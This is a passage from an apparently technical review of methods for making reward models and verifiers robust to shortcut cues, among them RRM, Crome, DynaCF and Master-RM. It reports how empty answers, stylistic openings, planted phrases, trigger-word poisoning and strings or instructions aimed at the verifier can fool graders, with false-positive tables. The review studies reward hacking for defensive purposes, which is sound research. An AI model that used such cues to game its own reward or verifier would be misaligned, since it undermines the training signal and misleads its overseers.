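Tests on untargeted biases are rare. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without shifting reliance to another. Twelve report that a policy trained with their method improved, but they don't track a stated set of other biases in the policy's answers.

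He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, report results by type of bad answer, which allows a rough test of transfer. They trained a language model to explain a reward model's preferences, then used it to find six cues: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, adding neighbouring topics, assertive wording and precise-sounding uncertainty. They had GPT-4o add these cues to rejected answers and fine-tuned three reward models on the resulting pairs. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning and after targeted fine-tuning.

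| Type of bad answer | FsfairX | RM-Mistral | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface features | 81.8 / 83.3 / 85.9 | 81.3 / 86.4 / 83.3 | 79.3 / 79.8 / 80.8 |
| Style | 74.6 / 79.8 / 78.8 | 72.0 / 75.6 / 75.1 | 80.3 / 79.8 / 79.8 |
| Sycophancy | 68.6 / 66.2 / 72.4 | 77.6 / 72.4 / 78.6 | 79.5 / 76.2 / 77.1 |
| Broken reasoning | 77.1 / 77.1 / 81.4 | 77.9 / 79.3 / 84.3 | 77.9 / 77.9 / 77.9 |
| Off-topic | 53.5 / 69.5 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 69.5 / 74.3 | 69.0 / 74.8 / 74.8 |

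The largest gains are on off-topic answers, but most of that improvement came from ordinary data. FsfairX, for example, gained 19.5 points, 16 of them from ordinary data. Without the comparison to ordinary data, the results would have looked like strong transfer from the six cues.

Broken reasoning is a better test of level 4, since none of the six cues resembles it. Targeted training beat ordinary training by four to five points on two reward models and made no difference on the third, which was the strongest to begin with. Judging by the percentages, the test had about 140 examples, so each gain is six or seven answers. The gains might also come from cleaner labels, because the researchers kept only rewritten pairs in which the preferred answer was still clearly better. On style, the category that most resembles the added cues, targeted training did no better than ordinary training. The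 results from He and colleagues are therefore compatible with a little transfer to unlisted problems but don't establish it.

In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, correcting one bias made other behavior worse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against a Skywork reward model and subtracted points for length. This changed the score and involved no hard negative training, but it also targeted a single named bias. As they increased the penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The same training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score low. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so the harm would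 not have shown up in a test that measured only length and multiple-choice accuracy.

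## Can a reward model be protected against cues that nobody listed?

Several recent methods train reward models using a general assumption about how cues differ from real quality, rather than a list of every cue. Each method protects against unlisted cues only where its assumption holds, so we can work out what kind of cue would get past it.

### Answers to the wrong question

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) assumes that cues depend only on the answer, while quality also depends on the prompt. An answer's length, bold type and phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" stay the same when it is paired with a different prompt. Developers can therefore weaken a reward model's reliance on such cues, without knowing what they are, by training it on answers paired with prompts they weren't written for.

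For each prompt, RRM takes the prompt's own chosen and rejected answers and adds the chosen and rejected answers to two other prompts picked at random. Six answers make 15 pairs. One is the original pair, and simple rules label the other 14:

- In eight pairs, only one answer belongs to the prompt. That answer wins, even if people had rejected it.
- In six pairs, neither answer belongs to the prompt, and the label is a tie.

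Under these rules, the wrong $42 solution to Tim's cable problem beats a correct solution to a problem about train times. A train solution that includes a promise to go step by step ties with a cake recipe without one.

A tie means the model should give each answer a probability of 0.5. If the opening adds a bonus b and the two answers are otherwise equally useless, the loss on the tie is −½[log σ(b) + log σ(−b)]. This loss is 0.69 at b = 0 and 1.13 at both b = 2 and b = −2, so a tie pushes the bonus towards zero from either side, whereas a hard negative can push it past zero.

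Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs and an ordinary reward model built on Gemma-2-9b-it. From a random half of the added pairs, they kept those on which the ordinary model's probability was off by at least 0.2, for a total of 2.4 million training pairs. The retrained model averaged 84.2% on RewardBench, up from 80.6%. It gained 14 points on difficult conversations and 5 on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The paper suggests that shortcut cues matter less in maths and code, which would explain a lack of improvement but not a loss. The loss may come from the pairs in which a wrong answer on the right subject is preferred to a correct answer on another subject, since these teach the model to reward relevance rather than correctness.

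A planted cue gives a more direct test. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to the chosen answers with a probability of 10% and retrained both models. They then sampled 8 or 64 answers per prompt, put the phrase before some of them at random, and had each reward model pick the best. The RRM model picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model. RRM's rules don't mention the phrase, so the method protected against an unlisted cue, although this cue fits the method's assumption perfectly.

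Much of the practical benefit may still come from correcting for length, a cue that people already know to list. When Liu and colleagues trained policies on the reward models' preferences, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 33.5% with the ordinary model and 52.5% with RRM. ODIN, a method that corrects for length alone, reached 48.3% and did slightly better than RRM on a second test.

The paper also offers a proof that training on the added pairs removes the influence of prompt-independent cues. But the original pairs stay in the training data, and they still reward the opening. A flexible reward model could fit all the data by giving every off-topic answer the same low score and adding a bonus for the opening only to on-topic answers. The result with the planted phrase suggests that networks don't fully do this, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

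A cue that depends on the prompt violates the assumption. Suppose the $42 solution repeats Tim's name and every price in the problem. Solutions to other problems don't contain these details, so whenever the $42 solution is paired with one of them, the answer with the details wins. The ties contain no examples of the cue and can't counteract this, so RRM would probably strengthen the model's reliance on it. This problem could arise in practice, since repeating the user's details was one of the six cues that He and colleagues found with their explainer.

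### Does training on paraphrases help with anything else?

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, assume that two answers with the same meaning deserve the same score. They had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each training answer y as ỹ, then trained a reward model r with the loss

L = (r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where s is the human rating. With α at 10, a one-point difference between an answer and its paraphrase costs as much as missing the human rating by 3.2 points.

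Their benchmark, also called reWordBench, changes RewardBench in 28 ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better. Some changes add typing errors or surround the text with quotation marks. Others are more adversarial, such as writing "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one. One change exposed a cue in RewardBench, where correct maths answers always put the result in a box and wrong ones always put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

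The table compares an ordinary reward model with one trained on the paraphrase loss. The first figure in each cell is for the ordinary model. The last two columns give the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Category | Accuracy on original inputs | Accuracy on changed inputs | Loss from paraphrases | Loss from other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 5.0 → 1.4 | 15.9 → 8.3 |
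| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 | 17.1 → 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 11.8 → 3.9 | 9.1 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 4.9 → 5.5 | 21.9 → 16.6 |

Training on paraphrases helped with other changes, but less than the last column suggests, because the retrained model was less accurate on the original inputs and its accuracy had less room to fall. On the changed inputs, accuracy rose three to four points in three categories and fell two points on safety. When Wu and colleagues used the paraphrases as ordinary extra examples instead, the largest gain was 2.5 points, so penalizing differences in score works better than adding data.

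Oddly, sensitivity to paraphrases stayed almost the same on difficult chat and reasoning, even though sensitivity to other changes fell. The model may have learned to vary its scores less in general. Most of the changes also affect both answers alike, so they test whether a ranking is stable more than whether a cue can raise a bad answer's score.

A paraphrase preserves meaning, so it can't expose a cue that is part of the meaning. If the $42 solution ends with the false claim that a maths teacher has checked it, a faithful paraphrase will include that claim too. The reward model can then reward both versions equally without increasing the paraphrase term.

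### Listing the good qualities instead

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that lists the qualities that should matter instead of the cues that shouldn't.

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, names the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one quality better or worse, with as few other changes as possible. The better version becomes the chosen answer.
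3. The researchers also attach pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to unrelated questions and label them as ties.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

Starting from the $34 solution, for example, the language model might misread "each" and arrive at $42 while leaving the layout alone. This gives a hard negative that differs mainly in its reasoning. Under a question about train times, the same two solutions tie. With Δ for the gap between two scores, the loss is

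L = −Σ log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The first sum covers pairs with a winner, the second covers ties, and λ is 1.

On RewardBench, Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM on three base models, each trained as two types of reward model. Crome had the higher average in all six comparisons, by 1.1 to 5.5 points. In the best case, it scored 87.8%, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for ordinary training. Most of the gains were on safety and reasoning. On difficult chat, where style is most likely to mislead, Crome beat RRM in three comparisons and lost in three.

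The researchers rebuilt reWordBench to test cues that Crome wasn't trained on. In its best setting, Crome did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change. The next table gives average accuracy when a weaker language model, Gemma 3 27B, did the rewriting.

| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.61 | 59.97 | 20.64 |
| RRM | 82.53 | 64.68 | 17.85 |
| Crome | 85.15 | 67.90 | 17.25 |

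Crome leads RRM by 3.2 points on the changed inputs and by 2.6 on the original ones, so it seems to judge answers better overall without being much less sensitive to irrelevant changes. Better judgment can still protect against unlisted cues because, in Alavi's analysis, a strong enough quality signal outweighs whatever cues remain. Crome's rewritten pairs should strengthen that signal.

The ties matter too, since a version trained without them did worse than every version that had them. Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for an idealized model, that the error depends only weakly on the number of possible cues. With five real qualities, going from 100 cues to 10,000 roughly doubles the number of rewritten pairs needed to keep the sampling part of the error constant. But the proof assumes that rewriting is perfect and that changing a quality never changes a cue. The paper gives an example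 that breaks the second assumption, a clearer answer that is also longer. Its appendix describes protection against drastically different cues as an open empirical question.

Crome still depends on a list, now of good qualities, and on a language model that can change one quality without changing anything else. If the language model adds a source whenever it makes an answer more accurate, the reward model could learn to reward sources, including an invented consumer report on cable prices in the $42 solution. Ties under unrelated questions would weaken a general preference for sources, but not a preference for sources on the question's subject, because the source is off topic under an unrelated question.

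### Giving less weight to pairs that depend on style

The methods so far add examples or rewritten answers to the training objective. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, keep the original pairs and change how much each one counts. Simple rules make edited versions of the chosen answer, for example by removing headings, cutting repetition or toning down confident phrases. During training, the current reward model scores these versions against the unchanged rejected answer. If m is the chosen answer's original lead and m_k is its lead after edit k, the pair's sensitivity s and weight w are

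s = average of |m − m_k| + μ · (share of edits with m_k < 0)

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

If the chosen answer leads by 2 points with headings and by 1.4 without them, and there are no other edits, s is 0.6 and the pair keeps 40% of its weight. The idea is that a pair whose ranking depends on headings mostly trains the model to reward headings.

The formula can also work against hard negative training. It adds the penalty μ whenever the chosen answer scores below the rejected one after an edit, even if it did so before the edit. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly can therefore lose weight, although hard negative training relies on them.

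In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the correct answer has the plainer style. On these, DynaCF raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the easy comparisons barely changed. The smaller model had been misled by style, and DynaCF brought it up to the level of guessing. Its overall score rose from 69.0% to 73.1%, but was only 66.4% when the researchers computed the sensitivities once, before training. A pair's dependence on a cue evidently changes as the model learns, and weights based on outdated sensitivities make the model less accurate.

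DynaCF measures how much each model relies on cues by editing answers, but the edits cover only length, formatting, verbosity and tone. RM-Bench's hard comparisons mostly test length and formatting. This approach works for other cues only if they also respond to one of these edits. The cue in the $42 solution, which repeats all of Tim's prices, does not. DynaCF discards any edited maths answer that doesn't keep every number, to avoid damaging a correct calculation, so the edits can't reveal a bonus for copied numbers.

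### A partner that can't see the picture

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied reward models that judge answers to questions about images. They trained a second copy on the same pairs with the images removed, a relative of the bias-only models used in language inference. If the main model's loss on a pair is L and the text-only copy's loss is L_t, the main model's loss gets the weight

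L_t / (L + L_t)

When L is 0.5, a pair that the text-only copy easily gets right (L_t = 0.1) has a weight of 0.17, and a pair that it gets badly wrong (L_t = 2) has a weight of 0.80. Training therefore concentrates on pairs for which the text alone isn't enough.

The researchers trained models on each of three datasets and tested them on all three. Their method raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5% on the datasets a model hadn't trained on, and lowered it from 91.4% to 90.2% on new examples from the training dataset. This is a large gain for a method that specifies only which part of the input cues come from, not the cues themselves. The datasets also differ in how people or models produced and labelled the answers, so the test covers more than the same cues in new examples.

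The POVID dataset shows how manufactured hard negatives can fail. Its rejected answers are standard answers with errors inserted. A model that never saw the images picked the right answer in 99.5% of POVID's test pairs, apparently because the insertions added details unrelated to the question. An ordinary reward model trained on POVID with images scored 100% on its test pairs but as low as 47.8% on another dataset. Kamath and colleagues found that caption models can learn to detect editing, and reward models evidently can too.

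The method assumes that the text alone reveals the cue. If good answers in the training data usually name the largest object in the picture, for example, a text-only copy can't use this cue. Pairs that the cue solves may then get more weight, and the main model may rely on it more. For an ordinary reward model, the equivalent of the text-only copy would be a model given answers without their prompts. It would miss the repeated prices in the $42 solution, just as RRM does.

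### Separating features inside the model

Other researchers try to separate wanted from unwanted features within the reward model. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the vector h that the model computes for an answer into two parts, z_c and z_n. Only z_c determines the reward. The loss has four main components:

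L = L_pref(z_c) + λ₁‖h − d(z_c, z_n)‖² − λ₂L_adv(z_n) + compression penalties

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second requires that a decoder d can rebuild h from the two parts, so that information isn't lost. The third trains an adversary to predict people's preferences from z_n and trains the encoder to make those predictions fail. The compression penalties limit how much information each part holds.

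The split model averaged 62.3% accuracy on dialogue datasets it hadn't trained on, compared with 59.7% for the ordinary model. Yang and colleagues also planted "Sure, here is the response:" in 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training answers. When they added the phrase to 30% of both chosen and rejected test answers, the ordinary model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained and tested without the phrase. The split model lost only 1.7 points. Yang and colleagues call this a test of sycophancy, though the phrase doesn't agree with anything the user said.

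The loss doesn't explain this success. When only one answer in a training pair had the phrase, that answer was preferred 94% of the time. Anything that predicts the label lowers L_pref if it is in z_c and helps the adversary if it is in z_n, so the loss should move such a reliable cue into z_c, which determines the reward. Compression may explain most of the success instead, since InfoRM, an earlier method with compression but no split, lost only 4.0 points. If so, the method depends on compression removing cues before it removes quality. That would fail for a short opening found in nearly every good answer, because the opening takes very little information to represent and predicts the label almost perfectly.

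*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses h as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given answer. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. The researchers altered answer pairs until reward models reversed a correct preference, either by paraphrasing the words that most affected the score or by adding a warning to the good answer and a reassurance to the bad one. In a deliberately poisoned model, a trigger word in the prompt also reversed the preference.

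One repair finds the features that rise most after such changes and suppresses them. Another leaves the reward model alone and learns a correction to its score from all the features:

corrected score = r(x, y) + c(x, y)

Training pushes c to restore the right order on altered pairs and to stay near zero on unaltered ones. In two recent Skywork models tested on safety questions, c restored 81% and 95% of the preferences that added warnings and reassurances had reversed, but 21% and 33% of those that paraphrases had reversed. The models kept at least 93% of their correct preferences on unaltered pairs. Suppressing features restored more of the preferences reversed by paraphrases (30% and 44%) but lowered one model's RewardBench 2 score from 83.0% to 59.6%.

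The features also help detect altered pairs. On the same safety questions, classifiers that used them recognized paraphrased pairs 92% to 95% of the time, while classifiers that used h itself did little better than guessing. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports that this advantage persists on unseen variants of the changes. But in their main tests, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each type of change, and a new variant of a known type is closer to level 2 than to level 4.

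Both repairs need examples of the changes they are meant to fix, so they assume a new cue will activate the same features as the old ones. An invented note from a maths teacher might, since it resembles the added reassurances. A cue that involves leaving something out probably wouldn't. Fein and colleagues found that reward models give lower scores to hedged answers, so a wrong answer can gain points by dropping "I'm not entirely sure". Suppressing overactive features can't remove that advantage, because the feature that lowers the score is active when the hedge is present.

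## Do generative verifiers trained on a few kinds of empty answer reject new kinds?

An empty answer, such as a single colon or the words "Thought process:", makes no attempt at the question. Many generative verifiers accept such answers even when given the reference answer. Zhao and colleagues trained a verifier called Master-RM on one kind of empty answer and tested it on others, which makes their experiment an unusually direct test of transfer to held-out cues.

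### Twenty thousand first sentences

They started from 160,000 ordinary examples that another team had released, with YES or NO labels from Qwen2.5-72B, a large language model. They then made hard negatives in three steps:

1. They picked 20,000 of the questions at random.
2. GPT-4o-mini solved each one step by step.
3. They kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it NO.

For a question about donations in a school class, the remaining sentence contained only a plan to find the mode, median and average. For Tim's cable problem, it might be "To find Tim's savings, we first work out the price of the bundle."

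The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, on all 180,000 examples. They tested it on ten empty answers, each used as the whole response. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Three were the English openers "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution", and the last three were the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of the ten appeared in the added training data. The five test sets contained about 18,000 questions in total.

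### Two effects in one headline

Master-RM accepts almost none of these answers. The other team had already trained the same 7B model on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone, so comparing that verifier with Master-RM shows how much the hard negatives added. The table gives the average false positive rate over the ten answers, in percent, with the highest rate for any single answer in brackets.

| Test set | Untuned 7B model | Ordinary training | Ordinary training plus hard negatives |
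|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from many subjects | 9.0 (15.7) | 0.1 (0.5) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| NaturalReasoning (open-ended questions) | 15.2 (23.2) | 5.2 (11.5) | 0.7 (2.9) |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 12.8 (25.4) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| MATH (competition maths) | 22.1 (31.0) | 0.1 (0.3) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 3.9 (8.6) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Overall | 12.6 (31.0) | 1.1 (11.5) | 0.1 (2.9) |

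The average fell by 12.5 points, and ordinary training accounts for 11.5 of them. The hard negatives then removed about nine-tenths of the remaining errors, nearly all of which were on NaturalReasoning. Ordinary training had left almost no errors on the maths sets, so Master-RM's zeros there are weak evidence of what hard negatives do. The worst case matters more than the average if a policy can search for the answer that works best, and the hard negatives lowered it by more points, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

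Ordinary training helped surprisingly much, given that Qwen2.5-72B, the model that supplied the labels, accepts 66.8% of these empty answers itself. The smaller model didn't learn to accept them too, presumably because the ordinary examples contain few empty answers for Qwen2.5-72B to mislabel.

Part of the first drop may come from the prompt rather than the training. The untuned model received a general prompt, while the two trained verifiers received the prompt that went with their data. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the untuned model's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, its average false positive rate across the five sets fell from 12.6% to 1.9%. Its worst case was still 22.2%.

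Ordinary verifier training doesn't always protect against empty answers as well as Master-RM's training does. General-Verifier and Omni-Judge accepted 9.7% and 14.3% of the empty answers on average, although they differ from Master-RM in more than their training data.

### How new were the test answers?

NaturalReasoning is the only test set on which the ordinary verifier made enough mistakes to show where the hard negatives helped. The next table gives the false positive rates for each answer on that test set. The last column is for a 32-billion-parameter version of Master-RM.

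| Empty answer | Ordinary training, 7B | With hard negatives, 7B | With hard negatives, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Thought process:" | 10.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| "Solution" | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Blank space | 11.5 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Colon | 11.0 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Comma | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Full stop | 1.2 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| "Solution" in Spanish | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5.4 |
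| "Solution" in Chinese | 0.0 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| "Solution" in Japanese | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

The first answer is closest to the training sentences because it is a full English sentence that promises a solution. Both sizes of Master-RM reject it every time, which is roughly level 2, transfer to a reworded cue. "Thought process:" and "Solution" are nearer to level 3. The symbols look nothing like the training sentences, yet the average rate for the four symbols fell from 6.4% to 1.0%, almost the same proportion as for the three English openers (8.6% to 1.0%). The 7B model evidently learned something broader than a list of opening phrases.

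The larger model, a 32B verifier, still accepts each empty answer 1% to 5% of the time, except the one most like its training data. There is no 32B verifier trained without the hard negatives to compare it with, so it is unclear whether they helped it less than they helped the smaller model or whether it was more prone to accept empty answers to begin with.

The 7B model may have learned a simple rule, which is to reject any response that gives no answer. All 20,000 hard negatives and all ten test answers fit this rule. The rule is correct, so learning it is an improvement, but it wouldn't help the model reject the wrong $42 solution to Tim's problem, which does give an answer. A verifier could learn to reject "Let's solve this problem step by step." when that is the whole response and still give the $42 solution a higher score for opening with it. Zhao and colleagues didn't test openings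 in front of full wrong solutions. They also leave to future work the cues that come late in a solution, such as phrases that suggest the writer has checked the result.

If "responses with no answer" is the cue family, the whole experiment stays within level 3. But not every verifier treats these responses as one family. On AIME, General-Verifier accepted three responses that introduce reasoning but contain none at very different rates: 87.0% for "Thought process:", 4.0% for the promise to go step by step and 0.1% for "Solution".

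### Did the verifier just learn to say no?

Every added example was labeled NO, so the training could have made Master-RM more likely to reject correct answers. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by comparing it with the ordinary verifier. On 500 solutions that five of the researchers judged by hand, Master-RM's chance-corrected agreement with the majority verdict was 0.90 and the ordinary verifier's was 0.91. On VerifyBench, a public test of verifiers, Master-RM scored 94.5% and the ordinary verifier 95.0%. On a harder version of the test, Master-RM scored 84.4% and the ordinary verifier 82.5%.

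These are reasonable checks. The 500 solutions were complete, and many complete solutions probably open with sentences like the ones in the hard negatives, so the correct ones among them would act as hard positives. But the overall scores combine wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, so they could hide a small shift towards rejection. The two error rates can differ widely. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

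### Variety and number

Master-RM's advantage shrank on test strings that researchers found later. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) reports that such strings fooled Master-RM on 9.6% of MATH problems and the verifier without hard negatives on 10.8%. These figures count a problem if any string in the set fools the verifier, so they aren't comparable with the averages above. Both verifiers had rejected the original ten answers almost every time on MATH, so the new strings revealed a weakness that those ten had not. Training on 20,000 first sentences as hard negatives had barely reduced that weakness.

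The hard negatives were numerous but all of one kind, and variety may matter more than number. Li and colleagues trained one judge on ten strings spread over nine kinds, and its false positive rate on held-out strings was 4%. When they trained it on the ten individually strongest strings instead, the rate was 98%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact gap could change in another run or with another judge. Mining hard negatives by score alone may therefore be risky, because the strongest examples may all exploit the same weakness. Truong and colleagues' retriever also transferred better after training on several kinds of negation than on one.

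*CompassVerifier* (2025) instead widens the training data with a third verdict, besides correct and incorrect, for invalid responses such as ones that break off or repeat themselves. Adding adversarial examples based on errors its developers had already observed raised accuracy from 84.0% to 86.4%. Since those examples target known errors, the gain is mostly evidence about level 1.

### Verifiers that reason and verifiers that only answer

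The form of a verifier's verdict may matter as much as the negatives it was trained on. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on 13 kinds of bad answer to 471 maths problems, including lone symbols, random characters, bare assertions that the answer is right and instructions addressed to the verifier. The table gives the average share that each verifier accepted.

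| Verifier | Writes out reasoning first | Trained to verify | Bad answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | no | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | yes | no | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | yes | no | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | yes | no | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | yes | no | 12.3 |
| The same model after fine-tuning | yes | yes | 18.8 |
| General-Verifier | yes | yes | 7.7 |
| xVerify, 0.5B | no | yes | 0.1 |
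| xVerify, 3B | no | yes | 0.4 |

Huang and colleagues call xVerify discriminative because it gives a verdict directly, and they call the other verifiers generative. In that sense, Master-RM and the ordinary verifier it builds on are also discriminative, since both output only YES or NO. This may be one reason ordinary training alone worked so well for them.

The researchers offer two explanations for the gap. First, when a verifier writes out its reasoning, an error in that reasoning can lead to a wrong verdict. In one case, the whole response was an opening curly bracket and the reference answer was 0.3. The verifier interpreted the bracket as the set {0.3}, treated that as equivalent to 0.3 and accepted the response. Second, training only on verdicts of right or wrong may teach a model to ignore irrelevant text, whereas a model that learns to write whole explanations has more chances to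 pick up stylistic cues.

No controlled experiment has tested either explanation. xVerify also differs from the other verifiers in its training data, and nobody has trained the same model on the same examples with and without written reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B reasons before its verdict and accepted only 1.2% of the bad answers, so reasoning alone doesn't make a verifier weak. Strictness might explain a little of xVerify's success. Among correct answers that a rule-based checker missed, xVerify's 3B version accepted 78% and General-Verifier accepted 86%. But that difference is far too small to account for their false positive rates of 0.4% and 7.7%.

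Ordinary verifier training does not always protect a model from being fooled, as the fine-tuned DeepSeek model shows. Huang and colleagues trained it on about 20,000 of its own written judgements, keeping only those whose verdict agreed with GPT-4o's. On the hard cases that the rule-based checker had missed, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But it became easier to fool with 11 of the 13 kinds of bad answer, and got better only at rejecting random characters and repeated words.

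The prompt complicates this comparison too. In their accuracy tests, the researchers showed the question to trained verifiers but not to untrained ones. If they did the same when testing bad answers, the question may account for part of the increase. This difference in prompts would also help explain why Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of empty answers in Zhao and colleagues' tests and almost none here. The prompt without the question also included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers. False positive rates therefore depend on both the verifier and its prompt, and rates from different studies shouldn't be compared as if they measured the model alone.

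### Does it help to reason before the verdict?

Zhao and colleagues tested written reasoning more directly by giving the same four untuned models two prompts, one asking only for a verdict and one asking for step-by-step reasoning first. For the reasoning prompt, they took the majority verdict of five attempts. The figures are average false positive rates for the ten empty answers, with the verdict-only prompt before each arrow and the reasoning prompt after it.

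| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many subjects | 9.0 → 34.6 | 51.4 → 5.3 | 55.0 → 30.8 | 66.2 → 43.4 |
| NaturalReasoning | 15.2 → 23.9 | 62.3 → 34.5 | 83.0 → 48.4 | 76.6 → 66.8 |
| GSM8K | 12.8 → 87.6 | 87.6 → 95.5 | 79.1 → 77.9 | 83.4 → 96.7 |
| MATH | 22.1 → 51.6 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 87.7 → 82.8 |
| AIME | 3.9 → 4.2 | 54.0 → 38.1 | 82.0 → 7.9 | 89.1 → 57.4 |

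The rate fell in 12 of the 20 comparisons and rose in the other 8. On every test set, reasoning helped Llama 3 8B and hurt Qwen2.5-7B.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models sometimes solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response they are supposed to judge. A model that reasons first has more opportunity to do this. This may explain why the results differ between test sets. On GSM8K, which is easy school maths, a model's own solution will usually match the reference, so it would say YES to any response. All four models accepted at least 78% of empty answers there when they reasoned first. The rates were much lower on AIME, where the models' own solutions are more often wrong. The explanation fits these results, but nobody has checked it by systematically reading the models' reasoning.

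The experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of voting. It also included no verifier trained on hard negatives, so we don't know whether Master-RM would do better or worse if it reasoned before answering.

### Hiding what the verifier doesn't need

If verifiers go wrong by solving the problem themselves, one remedy is to withhold the question. A verifier that sees only the reference answer "$34" and the response "Thought process:" has no problem to solve. This remedy needs no hard negatives and doesn't depend on which empty answer a policy produces. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning. Zhao and colleagues warn that a verifier often needs the question there to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

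*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea further for questions about pictures. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. When a criterion has a definite value, such as a time or a label, a language model only copies that value out of the answer, without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two. For the remaining criteria, the model, which never sees the picture, judges the answer against a reference text.

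When the model only copies out the final answer and a program checks it, the $42 solution would fail regardless of its opening, because the program would compare 42 with 34. In one example from the paper, the task was to name the part of a power plant that makes steam. The response described a "main heat exchange vessel" at length but never named the boiler. The model found no answer to copy, so the program gave no credit, while a language model that judged the response directly gave full credit.

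Yu and colleagues trained their model on 18,251 ordinary responses that several stronger models had scored. They then tested it on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately bad ones, 250 of each of four kinds. They used the bad responses only for testing, so the results show how well a verifier performs without training on such hard negatives. The first column of figures shows accuracy on ordinary responses, and the others show false positive rates. All figures are percentages, counted by criterion.

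| Setting | Ordinary responses | No final answer | Off topic | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Model sees the picture | 94.9 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Model sees the right values | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No comparison program | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

Removing any of the three protections raised the false positive rate for all four kinds of bad answer, though the increases were small, at most 4.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary responses hardly changed and was highest without the comparison program, so developers who looked only at accuracy would have removed that program and made the verifier easier to exploit.

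Master-RM's near-zero rates are for inputs like a lone colon, which is much easier to reject than a response with no final answer, where the rate is 11.5%. These responses discuss the problem at length and may mention the right value several times without giving it as the answer. For example, a response could work through Tim's bills and note $34 along the way but never say what he saves. The model sometimes copies out that value as though it were the answer. A verifier that rejects every lone colon may therefore still accept many of these longer responses.

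Yu and colleagues don't report how the untrained model handles the bad responses, so it is unclear how much of this resistance comes from training. They also didn't test transfer between the four kinds, which they could have done by training on some and withholding the rest, as McCoy and colleagues did with sentence constructions.

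## What happens when a policy optimizes against the repaired model?

Level 5 is the hardest test because a policy can find cues that the fixed tests missed, and one such cue can be enough to make the repair fail.

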